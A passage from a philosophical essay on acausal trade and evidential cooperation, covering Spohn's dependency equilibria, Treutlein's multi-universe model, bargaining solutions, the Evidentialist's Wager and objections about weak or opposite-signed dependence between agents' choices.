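The mediator's distribution fails this test, because each player keeps half the time although giving is worth more. Players who believed this distribution would all give. But once they are certain to give, keeping has probability zero, so its value is undefined. Evidential agents who are sure of their own acts have the same problem.

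Spohn's official definition avoids this by treating certainty as a limit. P is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on such that:

- every distribution in the sequence is strictly positive, meaning that it gives every pair of acts a probability above zero;
- the sequence converges to P;
- for both players, if an act a has a probability above zero in P, then the limit of V(a) along the sequence is at least as high as the limit of V(a′) for every alternative a′.

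Every conditional probability in the sequence is defined, so the players can compare an act they are sure to perform with one they are sure not to perform.

Spohn interprets the probabilities as beliefs. Nobody selects a joint distribution, and a player who chose its act by tossing a coin would only make that act independent of its partner's.

### Two equilibria in the giving game

To show that mutual giving is a dependency equilibrium, let ε be a small number that shrinks towards zero (1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on), and let the sequence consist of these distributions:

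| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **I give** | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| **I keep** | ε² | ε |

All four entries are above zero, and they add up to 1. As ε shrinks, the top left entry approaches 1, so the sequence converges to certain mutual giving. The two conditional probabilities are

P(partner gives | I give) = (1 − ε − 2ε²) / (1 − ε − ε²), which approaches 1

P(partner gives | I keep) = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε), which approaches 0

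In the limit, giving is worth 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 units and keeping is worth 0, so the only act that keeps a positive probability, giving, is also the better one. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the partner, and mutual giving is a dependency equilibrium. The values are already close to their limits at ε = 0.01, where giving is worth 1.9997 and keeping about 0.03.

For mutual keeping, let each agent give with probability ε, independently of the other, and let ε approach 0. The partner gives with probability ε whatever the agent does, so giving is worth 3ε − 1, which approaches −1, and keeping is worth 3ε, which approaches 0. Keeping is worth more, and it is the only act whose probability stays positive in the limit, so mutual keeping is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn points out that this is true of every Nash equilibrium.

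The proofs differ in what they assume about an act that almost never happens, and the same kind of assumption made the difference for the two copies that were 99% sure of keeping. The proof for giving assumes that the rare departures come mostly in matching pairs, while the proof for keeping assumes that they are independent. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, and doesn't specify which one describes a particular pair of agents. The matched sequence is right for exact copies, so they should give, but the independent sequence may be right for two strangers, in which case they should keep.

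This is enough to answer the objection that acausal trade is incoherent. The mutual giving equilibrium has two agents with two options each, a payoff for every outcome, and probabilities that obey the ordinary axioms, and each agent chooses the option it judges best. Any contradiction would have to be in the table above. But the model takes as given how each agent's act varies with the other's, so an agent that doesn't know this can't use the model to decide whether to give.

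*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a related idea, the "self-confirming linking", a belief about how agents' decisions are related that is true if the agents hold it. If two agents each believe that their acts will match, and both give for that reason, their acts do match. This explains how a trade could sustain itself once both agents held the belief, but not why either should start with that belief rather than another.

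### How little the definition rules out

The giving game has many more dependency equilibria. If a player believes both acts are possible, the acts must have the same expected value, which happens when the gap between the two conditional probabilities is exactly 1/3. Jeffrey's urn with an unknown proportion of "give" tickets is one example. More generally, for any g between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which each agent gives with probability g and expects 2g units. Spohn finds a similar family in his own version of the prisoner's dilemma.

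Some of the equilibria are lopsided. Suppose that we both give with probability 1/4, my partner alone gives with probability 1/2, and we both keep with probability 1/4. I expect 2 units whether I give or keep, and my partner expects 0 either way, so neither of us has a reason to change.

Spohn also proves that any pair of acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The proof supposes that a player who departs from its act in the pair should expect the other to fall back on the Nash equilibrium, so departing never leaves the player better off. Almost any mutually beneficial deal therefore qualifies, which is reassuring about consistency but doesn't help an agent work out which deal its partner has in mind.

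### Dependence without a causal loop

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense". If my act depends on my partner's and my partner's depends on mine, there appears to be a causal loop. He had the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper but dropped it because he doubted that it made sense. He first published it in Spohn (2003), *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*.

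His answer relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events may have a common cause even if neither causes the other. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a later manuscript also called *Dependency Equilibria*, call it a fallacy to infer that causally independent choices are also probabilistically independent. The two criminals in the original story of the prisoner's dilemma have long committed crimes together. They have had many chances to become alike in how they think, and they can still take this into account after the police put them in separate cells.

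Agents in different universes have no such shared past. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that the similarity of their algorithms and situations could play the same role, either as a common cause in an abstract sense or as a logical dependence without one. The mathematics is the same in both cases. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, including the joint distribution, and still refuse to give.

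### From superrationality to other universes

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* traces the wider idea to Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 *Scientific American* article on superrational thinkers. Superrational players of a prisoner's dilemma expect to reason alike, so they compare everyone cooperating with nobody cooperating. Philosophers have defended a similar "mirror principle", which says that two people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Either idea removes the two cells of the payoff table in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Dependency equilibria are more general because they also cover agents whose acts only sometimes match.

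Caspar Oesterheld applied superrationality to a large universe in *Multiverse-wide cooperation via correlated decision making* (2017). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* presents his proposal that agents who reason alike but have different goals should each pursue a compromise between everyone's goals. Oesterheld thought this could change what altruists do. For example, someone who campaigns for her own moral views has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. His paper uses a simple calculation to show that such cooperation is plausible, but doesn't model the different players, their beliefs or their utilities.

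### Treutlein's model

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* models trade between civilisations in causally separate universes. The number of these players, n, is finite and known to all of them. Each player has a type, which covers its values and what it can do. It knows its own type but not the others'. A player of type t assigns probability P(t′ | t) to any given other player having type t′. These beliefs all come from a prior distribution that the players share.

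Treutlein assumes that the universes contribute separately to each player's utility, so that a player can add up what happens in them. This holds for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, but not for someone who cares about average happiness across all universes. He also assumes that only a player's type matters, not which universe it lives in. If every player follows a plan that assigns an act to each type, a player of type t expects

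u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for the values of type t, and the sum runs over the types, including t itself. The first term is what the player does for its own values. When n is large, the second term swamps it.

The model represents dependence between players as a joint distribution over all their acts, given their types. Treutlein extends Spohn's definition of dependency equilibrium to this setting and proves a version of Spohn's general result: a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when all players pursue only their own values.

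Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when each type gains more from the others' compromises than it loses from its own. The loss is larger than it looks because, if players with my values compromise whenever I do, my values lose out in their universes as well as in mine.

In the paper's example, there are two types of player, and any other player is equally likely to be of either type. A player can produce 3 units for its own type's values and none for the other's, or it can compromise and produce 2 units for each. Suppose all players always make the same choice. With N other players, compromising is worth 2 + 2N to a player, because everyone produces 2 units for its values. Not compromising is worth 3 + 1.5N, because on average only half of the others share its values.

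| Other players | Everyone compromises | Nobody compromises |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 4.5 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 |
| **10** | 22 | 18 |

With one other player, even perfect dependence isn't enough to make compromising better. The other player may well share my values, and then its compromise is a second loss. With ten others, compromising is clearly better.

Beliefs about types can also make trade nearly worthless. If I am sure that everyone shares my values, there is nobody to trade with. Treutlein works out how fast the gains disappear when two equally common types each think that others are probably like themselves. The result depends on how quickly returns diminish as a player spends more on one set of values. His formulas give these gains, as a percentage of what each type would expect without trade:

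| Chance that another player has the other type | Utility is the square root of resources | Utility is the logarithm of resources (a billion units available) |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 93% |
| **25%** | 5% | 30% |
| **10%** | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability. As the probability falls, I expect fewer players of the other type, and each of them expects fewer of mine and so does less for me. With logarithmic returns, a player can do a lot for the other type while giving up little of what it values itself, so the gains shrink less as the probability falls.

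Players who reason differently reduce the gains in much the same way. Treutlein treats their acts as independent of the cooperators' acts, so these players get no weight in the comparison. The remaining players are weighted in proportion to how likely they are to be cooperators.

He is least comfortable with the assumptions that all players share a prior and that they have the same beliefs about how everyone's acts depend on everyone else's. He calls the second assumption too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes their beliefs agree.

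### How to divide the gains

The giving game has only one sensible deal, but players with many options have to settle on one of many deals without communicating. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem, although no bargaining takes place, because separated agents might each arrive at a solution that follows from a few natural principles.

He shows that players generally capture all the possible gains only if they all maximise the *same* weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If Alice would give up 1 unit of her own utility to produce 2 for Bob, while Bob would give up 3 of his to produce 1 for Alice, both could do better if each did a little more for themselves.

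This leaves the weights open. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utility functions so that all have the same variance, then adding them. Treutlein objects that this can make a player worse off than no deal. In his counterexample, one player can give up 1 unit to produce 3 for another, who has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utility functions already have the same variance, so the rule requires the first player to give up the unit. A player who cares only about its own utility function has no reason to join that deal.

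Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount the two of them spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so the first resources that each of them spends on it do the most good.

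| | Spent on Alice's goal | Spent on Bob's goal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 10 by Alice, 0 by Bob | 0 by Alice, 5 by Bob | 10 | 3.16 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 8.15 by Alice, 3.15 by Bob | 1.85 by Alice, 1.85 by Bob | 11.3 | 3.85 |

Alice gains 1.3 and Bob gains about 0.7. Treutlein argues for this solution partly because several sets of plausible axioms lead to it and partly because it is simple enough for others to find. He describes the inference from "I choose this solution" to "similar agents choose it too" as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a derived result.

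The solution also depends on what would happen without a deal, which is unclear for agents who never negotiate. And it may not be stable with more than two players. In another of his examples, three players would each get 3 units on their own. The Nash bargaining solution gives two of them 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two would get 5 each if they left the third out and cooperated only with each other. If every player sees this, it is not obvious which other players are more likely to cooperate given that one does.

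These difficulties are about which deal to make. They don't suggest that the players have no decision to make, just as a dispute over a price doesn't show that nobody can buy or sell.

### Many partners with weak links

The two-player giving game requires strong dependence, because the partner must be more than a third likelier to give if the agent gives. With enough partners, much weaker dependence is sufficient.

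Suppose that an act costs me 1 unit, that there are N partners who can each give me 3 units, and that each partner is 0.001 likelier to give if I give than if I keep. The difference in value between giving and keeping is

V(give) − V(keep) = 3 × 0.001 × N − 1 = 0.003N − 1

With 333 partners this is −0.001, so I should keep. With 334 it is +0.002, so I should give. With 1,000 it is +2. As with a single partner, it makes no difference how likely the partners are to give in the first place.

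The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on a number of assumptions:

- I evaluate my acts by conditional expectation. Under CDT, giving is worse by 1 however many partners there are.
- The figure of 0.001 takes account of everything I know when I choose, including which way I am leaning.
- It is also the average over all the partners. They needn't be independent of each other, because expected values add up even when acts are correlated, but a partner who becomes *less* likely to give counts against the total.
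- The partners exist. If each has only a 10% chance of existing, and the 0.001 applies only if it does, I need 3,334 possible partners.
- Each gift is worth 3 units to me however many others I receive, and I care only about the expected total. I don't mind risk, and I don't ignore small probabilities.
- I pay 1 unit once, however many partners there are, and each partner's single act can bring me the full 3 units.
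- My giving is not evidence of anything else that I would mind.

The model assumes that I give up 1 unit only once, however many partners receive my gift. If each agent's gift could go to only one recipient, chosen at random, the number of possible recipients would grow in proportion to the number of partners giving. On average I would then receive only 0.001 more gifts if I gave than if I didn't. Those are worth 0.003 units, which is less than the 1 unit I give up, however many partners there are.

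Treutlein's players avoid this because they care about what happens in other universes. When a civilisation does something for my values, that single act benefits everyone who shares them.

But this brings back the cost of compromise by agents like me. Suppose that half of the N other agents share my values and that they too are each 0.001 likelier to give if I do. When they give, my values lose 1 unit instead of gaining 3. The advantage of giving is then

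0.003 × N/2 − 0.001 × N/2 − 1 = 0.001N − 1

and I need more than 1,000 other agents instead of 334.

The 0.001 matters just as much when the number of partners is very large. With a million partners and nobody else to consider, giving is better than keeping by 2,999 units if each partner is 0.001 more likely to give when I do, but worse by 3,001 if each is 0.001 less likely. Treutlein mentions that a cooperator might well expect some other agents to be less cooperative if she cooperates, though he leaves this out of his model. An agent that expects a vast number of partners therefore needs a reason to think the average dependence is positive, and the model can't provide one because it takes the dependence as an input.

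## Whether anyone could have the probabilities such a trade needs

Premise (4) of the objection is that no usable conditional probabilities connect the partners' acts. An evidential agent only needs to know whether the gap between p and q is big enough, not their exact values. The gap must be more than 1/3 with one partner, but it can be much smaller with many. How the agent could know whether the gap is big enough depends on what sort of partner it has.

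### From an exact copy to a stranger

Premise (4) is false of exact copies, since their shared program puts p close to 1 and q close to 0.

A near copy might be the same program with different memories of the last hour. Many such differences are irrelevant, but small divergences can add up. Suppose that at each step the two have a 90% chance of continuing to reason alike, and that the partner's choice becomes independent once their reasoning diverges. The gap is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.31 after eleven, which is too small for the trade.

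Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that people underestimate how easily the correlation between similar agents' choices can break. He imagines telling one person the same fact on two different days and in two different ways. Her mood, or the status of whoever told her, could lead the two versions of her to different beliefs, and then to choices that are no longer evidence about each other. (He published the post later, warning that it may not reflect his current views.) This worry is serious for people but less so for software, because someone can run two near copies thousands of times and count how often they agree.

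Agents trained or raised in similar ways are an intermediate case. An observer can't derive their choices from shared code, but can estimate p and q from the choices of many such pairs. As with the generous agents who tended to have generous partners, the data has to come from agents who chose for similar reasons.

An agent dealing with a stranger in another universe has no code to read and no record to consult, so it has to rely on general theories. It may learn from cosmology that the universe is large enough to contain many other agents, and get some idea of what they tend to want from the theory of evolution. The agent also knows that at least one mind, its own, has thought about acausal trade, which is some reason to expect that others have too. And if successful agents tend to reason in similar ways because those ways work, strangers who consider the same question may reach the same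 answer. Only this last point bears directly on the gap between p and q, and it doesn't establish how big the gap is. So premise (4) is plausible mainly for strangers.

### Whether self-knowledge removes the dependence

The tickle defence holds that once a smoker notices his craving, his choice to smoke gives him no further evidence about his genes. This argument threatens trade with strangers more than trade with copies. Strangers don't share a program, so any correlation between their choices comes from some general fact that affects both, such as how persuasive minds like theirs find the case for giving. An agent that notices how persuasive it finds the case already has most of the evidence about the stranger that its own choice would provide. Its final choice may depend on a passing mood that the stranger doesn't share.

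A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the case for giving either does or doesn't persuade minds of the relevant type. If it does, each agent gives with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, each gives with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The more confident an agent is that the case persuades such minds, the less its own act adds:

| Agent's confidence before it acts | Gap between p and q | Partners needed to make giving better |
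|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.36 | 1 |
| **90%** | 0.17 | 2 |
| **99%** | 0.022 | 16 |
| **100%** | 0 | No number is enough |

Each partner can give the agent 3 units, and the agent gives up 1 unit in total, however many partners there are. With one partner, moderate self-knowledge is enough to make keeping the unit the better choice. With thousands, keeping it is better only if the agent is almost certain how minds like its own respond, and its own reaction to one argument can hardly justify that certainty.

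Some defenders of evidential cooperation suggest another solution, which is to settle on a policy early, before learning things that would weaken the dependence. This helps if the agent can bind itself to the policy. But adopting a policy is also an act, and an agent can notice that it is inclined to adopt one just as it can notice that it is inclined to give.

### Whether the partner responds to what the agent does

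A partner's generosity is a reason to give only if it varies with the agent's own act. In a forum exchange in 2026, a defender of acausal trade imagined a student of history who learns of a civilisation that wanted apples put in particular places and would give to charity in return. The student thinks its descendants probably still exist and would honour the arrangement, so he puts an apple in the right spot. A critic replied that the example relies on the descendants checking for the apple, in which case the apple causes the gift. If they don't check and just expect people to put out apples, the charity gets the money even if the student puts out no apple.

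One answer is that the partner might model this agent in particular. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses the term "acausal trade" for agents reaching an agreement by simulating each other, and treats evidential cooperation as a related idea. But there may be too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all. A participant in the forum thread on simulations quoted in the first section argued that civilisations could only simulate a sample and trade based on its statistics. Each would then be tempted to benefit from the others' generosity without contributing, and trade might break down.

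Another participant replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilisation could reward only those it sees rewarding the civilisations they simulate. This arrangement is consistent, but if everyone simulates the civilisations that are easiest to find, an unusual one may never be simulated, despite the average.

Evidential cooperation doesn't need anyone to observe the agent. In the model above, the partner never considers the agent, yet the agent's act is evidence about how many others give. An agent that thinks "they will give or not regardless of me" reasons like a causal decision theorist, so this part of the objection is the old disagreement between CDT and EDT.

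The two kinds of trade also need different information. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post that answers common objections, wrote that learning a lot about one's partner seems good for classic acausal trade and bad for evidential cooperation, and suspected that this was because the two involve learning different things. That seems right. An agent gets p and q by learning how its partner's act depends on its own. If it instead learns what the partner does, p and q become equal, unless it can infer its own act from the same information, as an exact copy could.

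Dependence need not be mutual, because agents can have different information. Suppose Alice's act gives her evidence about Bob's, Bob's gives him evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's gives him evidence about Alice's. If Alice helps Bob, the corresponding act for Bob is to help Charlie, which does nothing for her. She should instead help Charlie, whose act is evidence about hers. The corresponding act for Bob is then to help Alice, and for Charlie to help Bob, so all three benefit even though no two of them exchange favours directly.

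### Too many possible partners

A critic in the 2026 exchange complained that stories about acausal trade usually feature two agents who can model each other in detail. In reality, he said, the possible agents far outnumber the atoms in the visible universe. Those that care whether there are apples in a certain spot may be one in 10¹⁰⁰ or fewer, and half of those may want the spot empty.

An agent can group partners by the features that affect its choice, as an insurer groups drivers, and doesn't have to model each one individually. Defenders of evidential cooperation also suggest describing the choice more abstractly. Civilisations with quite different resources might all have to decide whether to commit to helping the other agents who cooperate, and one agent's decision could be evidence about the others' decisions even if they carry out the commitment in different ways.

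It is still hard to know what would help. Some norms, such as asking for consent before entering somebody else's territory, may appeal to almost any civilisation. But a sceptic about this idea remarked that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons nobody on Earth has thought of.

Stuart Armstrong ended his series of forum posts on acausal trade by saying that he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems but had mostly found practical ones. He set aside the theoretical questions of how to treat infinitely many agents and whether agents should honour deals they would have made before they existed. The practical problems are that agents may be too unusual to predict, may want incompatible things, may disagree about what is fair, or may be designed not to trade. When fewer agents take part, each has less reason to contribute. Armstrong still thought there could be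 so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. He warned that the other agents "exist only in our heads", so biases and errors in imagining them matter a great deal.

His list supports premise (4) in some cases, but it isn't an argument that the idea of acausal trade is confused. Each item affects either how likely the partner is to act in a corresponding way or how much its act would be worth.

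### Partners who are similar in the wrong way

An agent may have the least reason to trade with the partners whose acts depend most on its own. Buhler says that for two agents' choices to be evidence about each other, the agents must have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. He compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which could have evolved separately but probably have a common origin. Agents that meet all his conditions probably also have similar origins, and so similar values, which may leave them less to gain from trade.

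Buhler concludes that the agents whose choices correlate with a given person's either share her values, so there is nothing to trade, or have values she can't predict, so trying to help them will probably waste her effort. DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar view in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with the choices of agents who share their values than with those of other agents. He thinks this gives humans and early AIs, and probably advanced ones, a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should guide their actions.

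A toy model used by defenders of evidential cooperation shows what is at stake. There are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including me, share my values. Each agent can either take 1 dollar for its own values or have 3 dollars spread evenly over everybody's. In the second case, my values get 3 cents. Whichever I choose, other agents become slightly likelier to make the same choice:

| Increase for agents with my values | Increase for other agents | Expected dollars for my values if I take the dollar | Expected dollars if I share |
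|---|---|---|---|
| **0.002** | 0.001 | 21.0 | 30.3 |
| **0.001** | 0.0005 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| **0.002** | 0.0005 | 21.0 | 15.5 |

Halving how strongly all other agents' choices depend on mine doesn't change which option is better, but halving it only for agents with different values does. For the trade to be the better option with these payoffs, those agents' choices must depend on mine at least about a third as strongly as the choices of agents who share my values. A very large universe doesn't help, because adding more agents of both kinds leaves this ratio the same.

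Defenders reply that good reasoning may converge even among agents with different goals, and that some acts would help a wide range of values. Their main practical suggestion is to make future AI systems cooperative towards other value systems. Nobody has measured the ratio, and defenders describe its size as highly contested. Buhler says he fully accepts the argument for evidential cooperation in theory but denies that it should change what people do, which means he has compared the options and found sharing worse.

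### Partners who respond in opposite ways

Some partners may be *less* likely to give if the agent gives. Suppose the agent has a million possible partners, each of whom can give it 3 units, and giving costs the agent 1 unit. If the agent gives, some partners are 0.001 more likely to give, and the rest are 0.001 less likely.

| Partners likelier to give if I do | Partners less likely to give if I do | Advantage of giving |
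|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | −1 |
| 500,200 | 499,800 | +0.2 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | +599 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | −601 |

If the two groups are equal, the total dependence is zero and I lose the unit. The objection doesn't require me to think they are equal, because the expected advantage is also −1 if I think the third and fourth rows are equally likely.

Philosophers make a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They object that other possible gods might punish the same belief. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" version of this reply for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands one's wallet in return for an unlikely but enormous reward. The "many partners" version for acausal trade is that for each partner who rewards a gift,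 there may be another who punishes it.

This question matters for the argument MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) make in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that the existence of agents with correlated choices raises the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. They also consider agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do. They reply that you should infer that more agents are like you than unlike you, unless you have some reason to think you are special, and that it would be a striking coincidence if the two groups were exactly the same size.

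The second reply is not enough, because not knowing which group is bigger has the same effect on the expected value as exact equality. The first is better, because agents that systematically reasoned badly would be less likely to survive, so agents who reason in useful ways probably outnumber agents who do the reverse. This argument applies less well to what MacAskill and colleagues call an evil twin, who makes the same choice as you but wants the opposite outcome. In their example, you and the twin each choose between boxes of money, and he gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the good done by the one you support. His amounts are half as large as yours, so your evidential reason to take one box falls from 9,600 dollars to 4,800, while your causal reason to take both stays at 10,000.

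A very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so we can't assume that evil twins are rare among good reasoners. But each of us knows of one agent with our own goals and way of reasoning, ourselves, and knows of no evil twin. This is weak evidence that evil twins are less common, but with a million partners, a slight majority of favourable responses would be enough. In the example, I should give if I expect at least 500,167 of them, or 50.02%, to respond favourably. It is hard to explain why the right figure is 50.02% rather than 49.98%.

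### Trade, voting and moral rules

Some participants in forum discussions try to make acausal trade more credible by arguing that ordinary trade, voting, dealings between generations and moral reasoning already have the same structure. People constantly act on predictions of what others will do, without formal proofs or simulations. On this view, trade between two agents in separate universes is an extreme case of what people already do.

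Most everyday examples contain a causal link, as the purchase of the second-hand camera did. Someone might carry out her dead parents' wishes in the hope that her children will carry out hers. Her parents can't reward her, but her children can see what she does and learn from it. The example would be closer to acausal trade if she did it in secret, but then it would be less obvious why she should expect her children to carry out her wishes.

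Voting is a better example. Suppose that 10,000 people think much as a certain voter does, and that each is 1 percentage point more likely to vote if she votes. If she votes, she should expect 100 more votes from them, although her vote doesn't cause theirs. An evidential agent can count those votes as a reason to vote, but a causal agent can't. The voter's evidence for the 1-point figure, however, comes from living among these people, reading the same news and seeing past results. Once she knows how motivated people like her are this year, she may learn little more about their turnout from her own vote. She would have no past results or shared news from which to estimate a similar figure for a stranger in another universe.

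A sceptic doubted that voters reason in this way. He said most people vote out of habit, like rocks with "Vote" painted on them. He came to think that this still counted as coordination, and that there is a gradual progression from painted rocks to agents that model each other. Another participant replied that it isn't enough for two similar things to behave alike, and that at least one of them must be affected by a model of what would follow from choosing differently. Premise (1) implies the same, since two rocks painted "give" match perfectly though neither compares giving with keeping.

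Moral rules resemble acausal trade less than they seem to. Someone who asks "what if everybody did that?" before dropping litter usually doesn't think that her dropping it is evidence that everybody will. The question would matter just as much to her if her choice were no evidence of what others would do (that is, if p and q were equal). She may be right to follow the rule, but she doesn't follow it because she expects something in return.

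### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who is unsure how her partners respond may also be unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent in this position should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They call this argument the Evidentialist's Wager.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure, each of which saves a life. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. In evidential terms, one box is worth 9.9 lives and two boxes are worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8. In causal terms, taking both is better by 1 life. An agent who is only 1% confident in EDT could weight these differences by her confidence in each theory:

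in favour of one box: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088

in favour of two boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

So far, she should take both boxes. Suppose other agents elsewhere face the same problem, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each adds 0.088 lives to the evidential difference and nothing to the causal one. The two sides balance at 1,025 such agents, and with more than that, she should take one box. MacAskill and colleagues think this number is modest, since by one estimate the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future human lives.

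The giving game works in the same way. With N partners, each 0.001 likelier to give if the agent gives, EDT values giving at 0.003N − 1 more than keeping, while CDT values it at 1 less. If e is the agent's confidence in EDT, the weighted advantage of giving is

e × (0.003N − 1) − (1 − e) × 1 = 0.003Ne − 1

With e at 1%, the agent should give if it has at least 33,334 partners.

The calculation assumes that it makes sense to weigh one decision theory against another. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues describe a Newcomb problem in which Box A is certain to be empty. A causal decision theorist is indifferent between taking one box and two, while EDT strongly favours one. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT surely ought to take one box, since according to CDT she loses nothing by doing so. They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory. Paying 5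 dollars to read it before deciding who gets the cure seems sensible, although EDT and CDT both imply that this would waste the money.

MacAskill and colleagues also need a common scale for comparing the stakes under EDT and CDT. They argue that the two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so the agent can use the same values for both. This seems reasonable. A harder problem is that an agent who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about how to weigh them. One possible rule is to follow whichever theory she thinks is most likely to be correct, which would mean ignoring the Wager. She would then need another theory to choose between the rules, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this regress is a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

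An infinite universe adds another difficulty, because infinitely many agents would save infinitely many lives whether each saved ten or one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing larger and larger regions around the agent. An act is better if, beyond some size, every region has a higher expected value given that act. But moving the same people to different places can then reverse the ranking of acts, even if everybody's life goes just as well as before.

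### Tiny probabilities

The Wager may prove too much, because it implies that an agent with any confidence in EDT above zero should give if it has enough partners. An agent whose confidence is one in a billion should give if it has about 333 billion partners, and a large enough universe would contain that many.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes where such reasoning can lead. Someone repeatedly offers you ten times as many years of happy life in return for a 0.1% reduction in your chance of getting them. Each offer looks good, but after accepting about 50,000, your chance of success is less than one in 10²¹, and you almost certainly die soon. Philosophers call a theory that endorses such bets fanatical. Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that those who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their rankings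 of options depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

Defenders of evidential cooperation accept that the objection applies to someone who thinks CDT is almost certainly correct and cooperates only because of the Wager. They deny that such certainty is justified. They also distinguish two ways in which a dependence of 0.001 could arise with a million partners:

- Each partner has a separate 0.1% chance of being one whose act matches the agent's. There are then almost certainly between 900 and 1,100 such partners.
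- There is a 0.1% chance that all million partners' acts match the agent's, and a 99.9% chance that none do.

The expected number of partners who respond is 1,000 in both cases. In the first, the agent can be nearly sure that some partners respond, while in the second it is betting on a tiny probability that any do. An agent's situation resembles the first case if its main doubt is about each partner's individual quirks. It resembles the second if the doubt is about whether minds in different universes reason alike at all, because the same fact would settle the matter for every partner.

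### When the expected value has no definite sign

An agent may be unable to tell whether its partners are, on average, more or less likely to give if it gives, because it has weak arguments on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. It could then treat any average dependence between −0.001 and +0.001 as reasonable rather than settle on one figure. With a million partners, the advantage of giving would lie anywhere between −3,001 and +2,999 units, so EDT would not determine whether the agent should give.

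This is different from thinking that good and bad responses are equally likely, in which case the average would be zero and EDT would recommend keeping. Here no single average represents what the agent believes. DiGiovanni thinks that uncritically accepting precise Bayesianism, roughly the view that a rational agent should always have exact probabilities, is a more important mistake than those he has criticised in discussions of acausal trade. If he is right, premise (4) may be true of strangers in the sense that an agent can describe how their acts might depend on its own, but its evidence doesn't even justify a view on whether the total is positive or negative.

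Leaning towards CDT doesn't avoid the problem. If the agent is 90% confident in CDT and weighs the theories as in the Wager, the advantage of giving could be anywhere between −301 and +299. The vast evidential stakes were supposed to settle whether to give, but they make this range so wide that the agent can't tell whether giving is better.

Defenders of evidential cooperation reply that everyone faces this problem. If the universe is large and distant agents' acts do depend on ours, then any choice may be evidence of good or bad things far away, including the choice to ignore acausal trade and donate to an ordinary charity. One possible response is to act as if there were no such dependence, because otherwise we can't tell what to do. The defenders are uncomfortable with this response, since the same principle would require people to ignore any possibility that made their choices too hard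 to evaluate.

The agent in the giving game must still keep its unit or give it away. It could adopt a rule of giving only if every reasonable estimate favours giving, or of following CDT whenever the evidential calculation gives no answer. Under either rule it would keep the unit, but it would give under a rule that considered only the best possible result.
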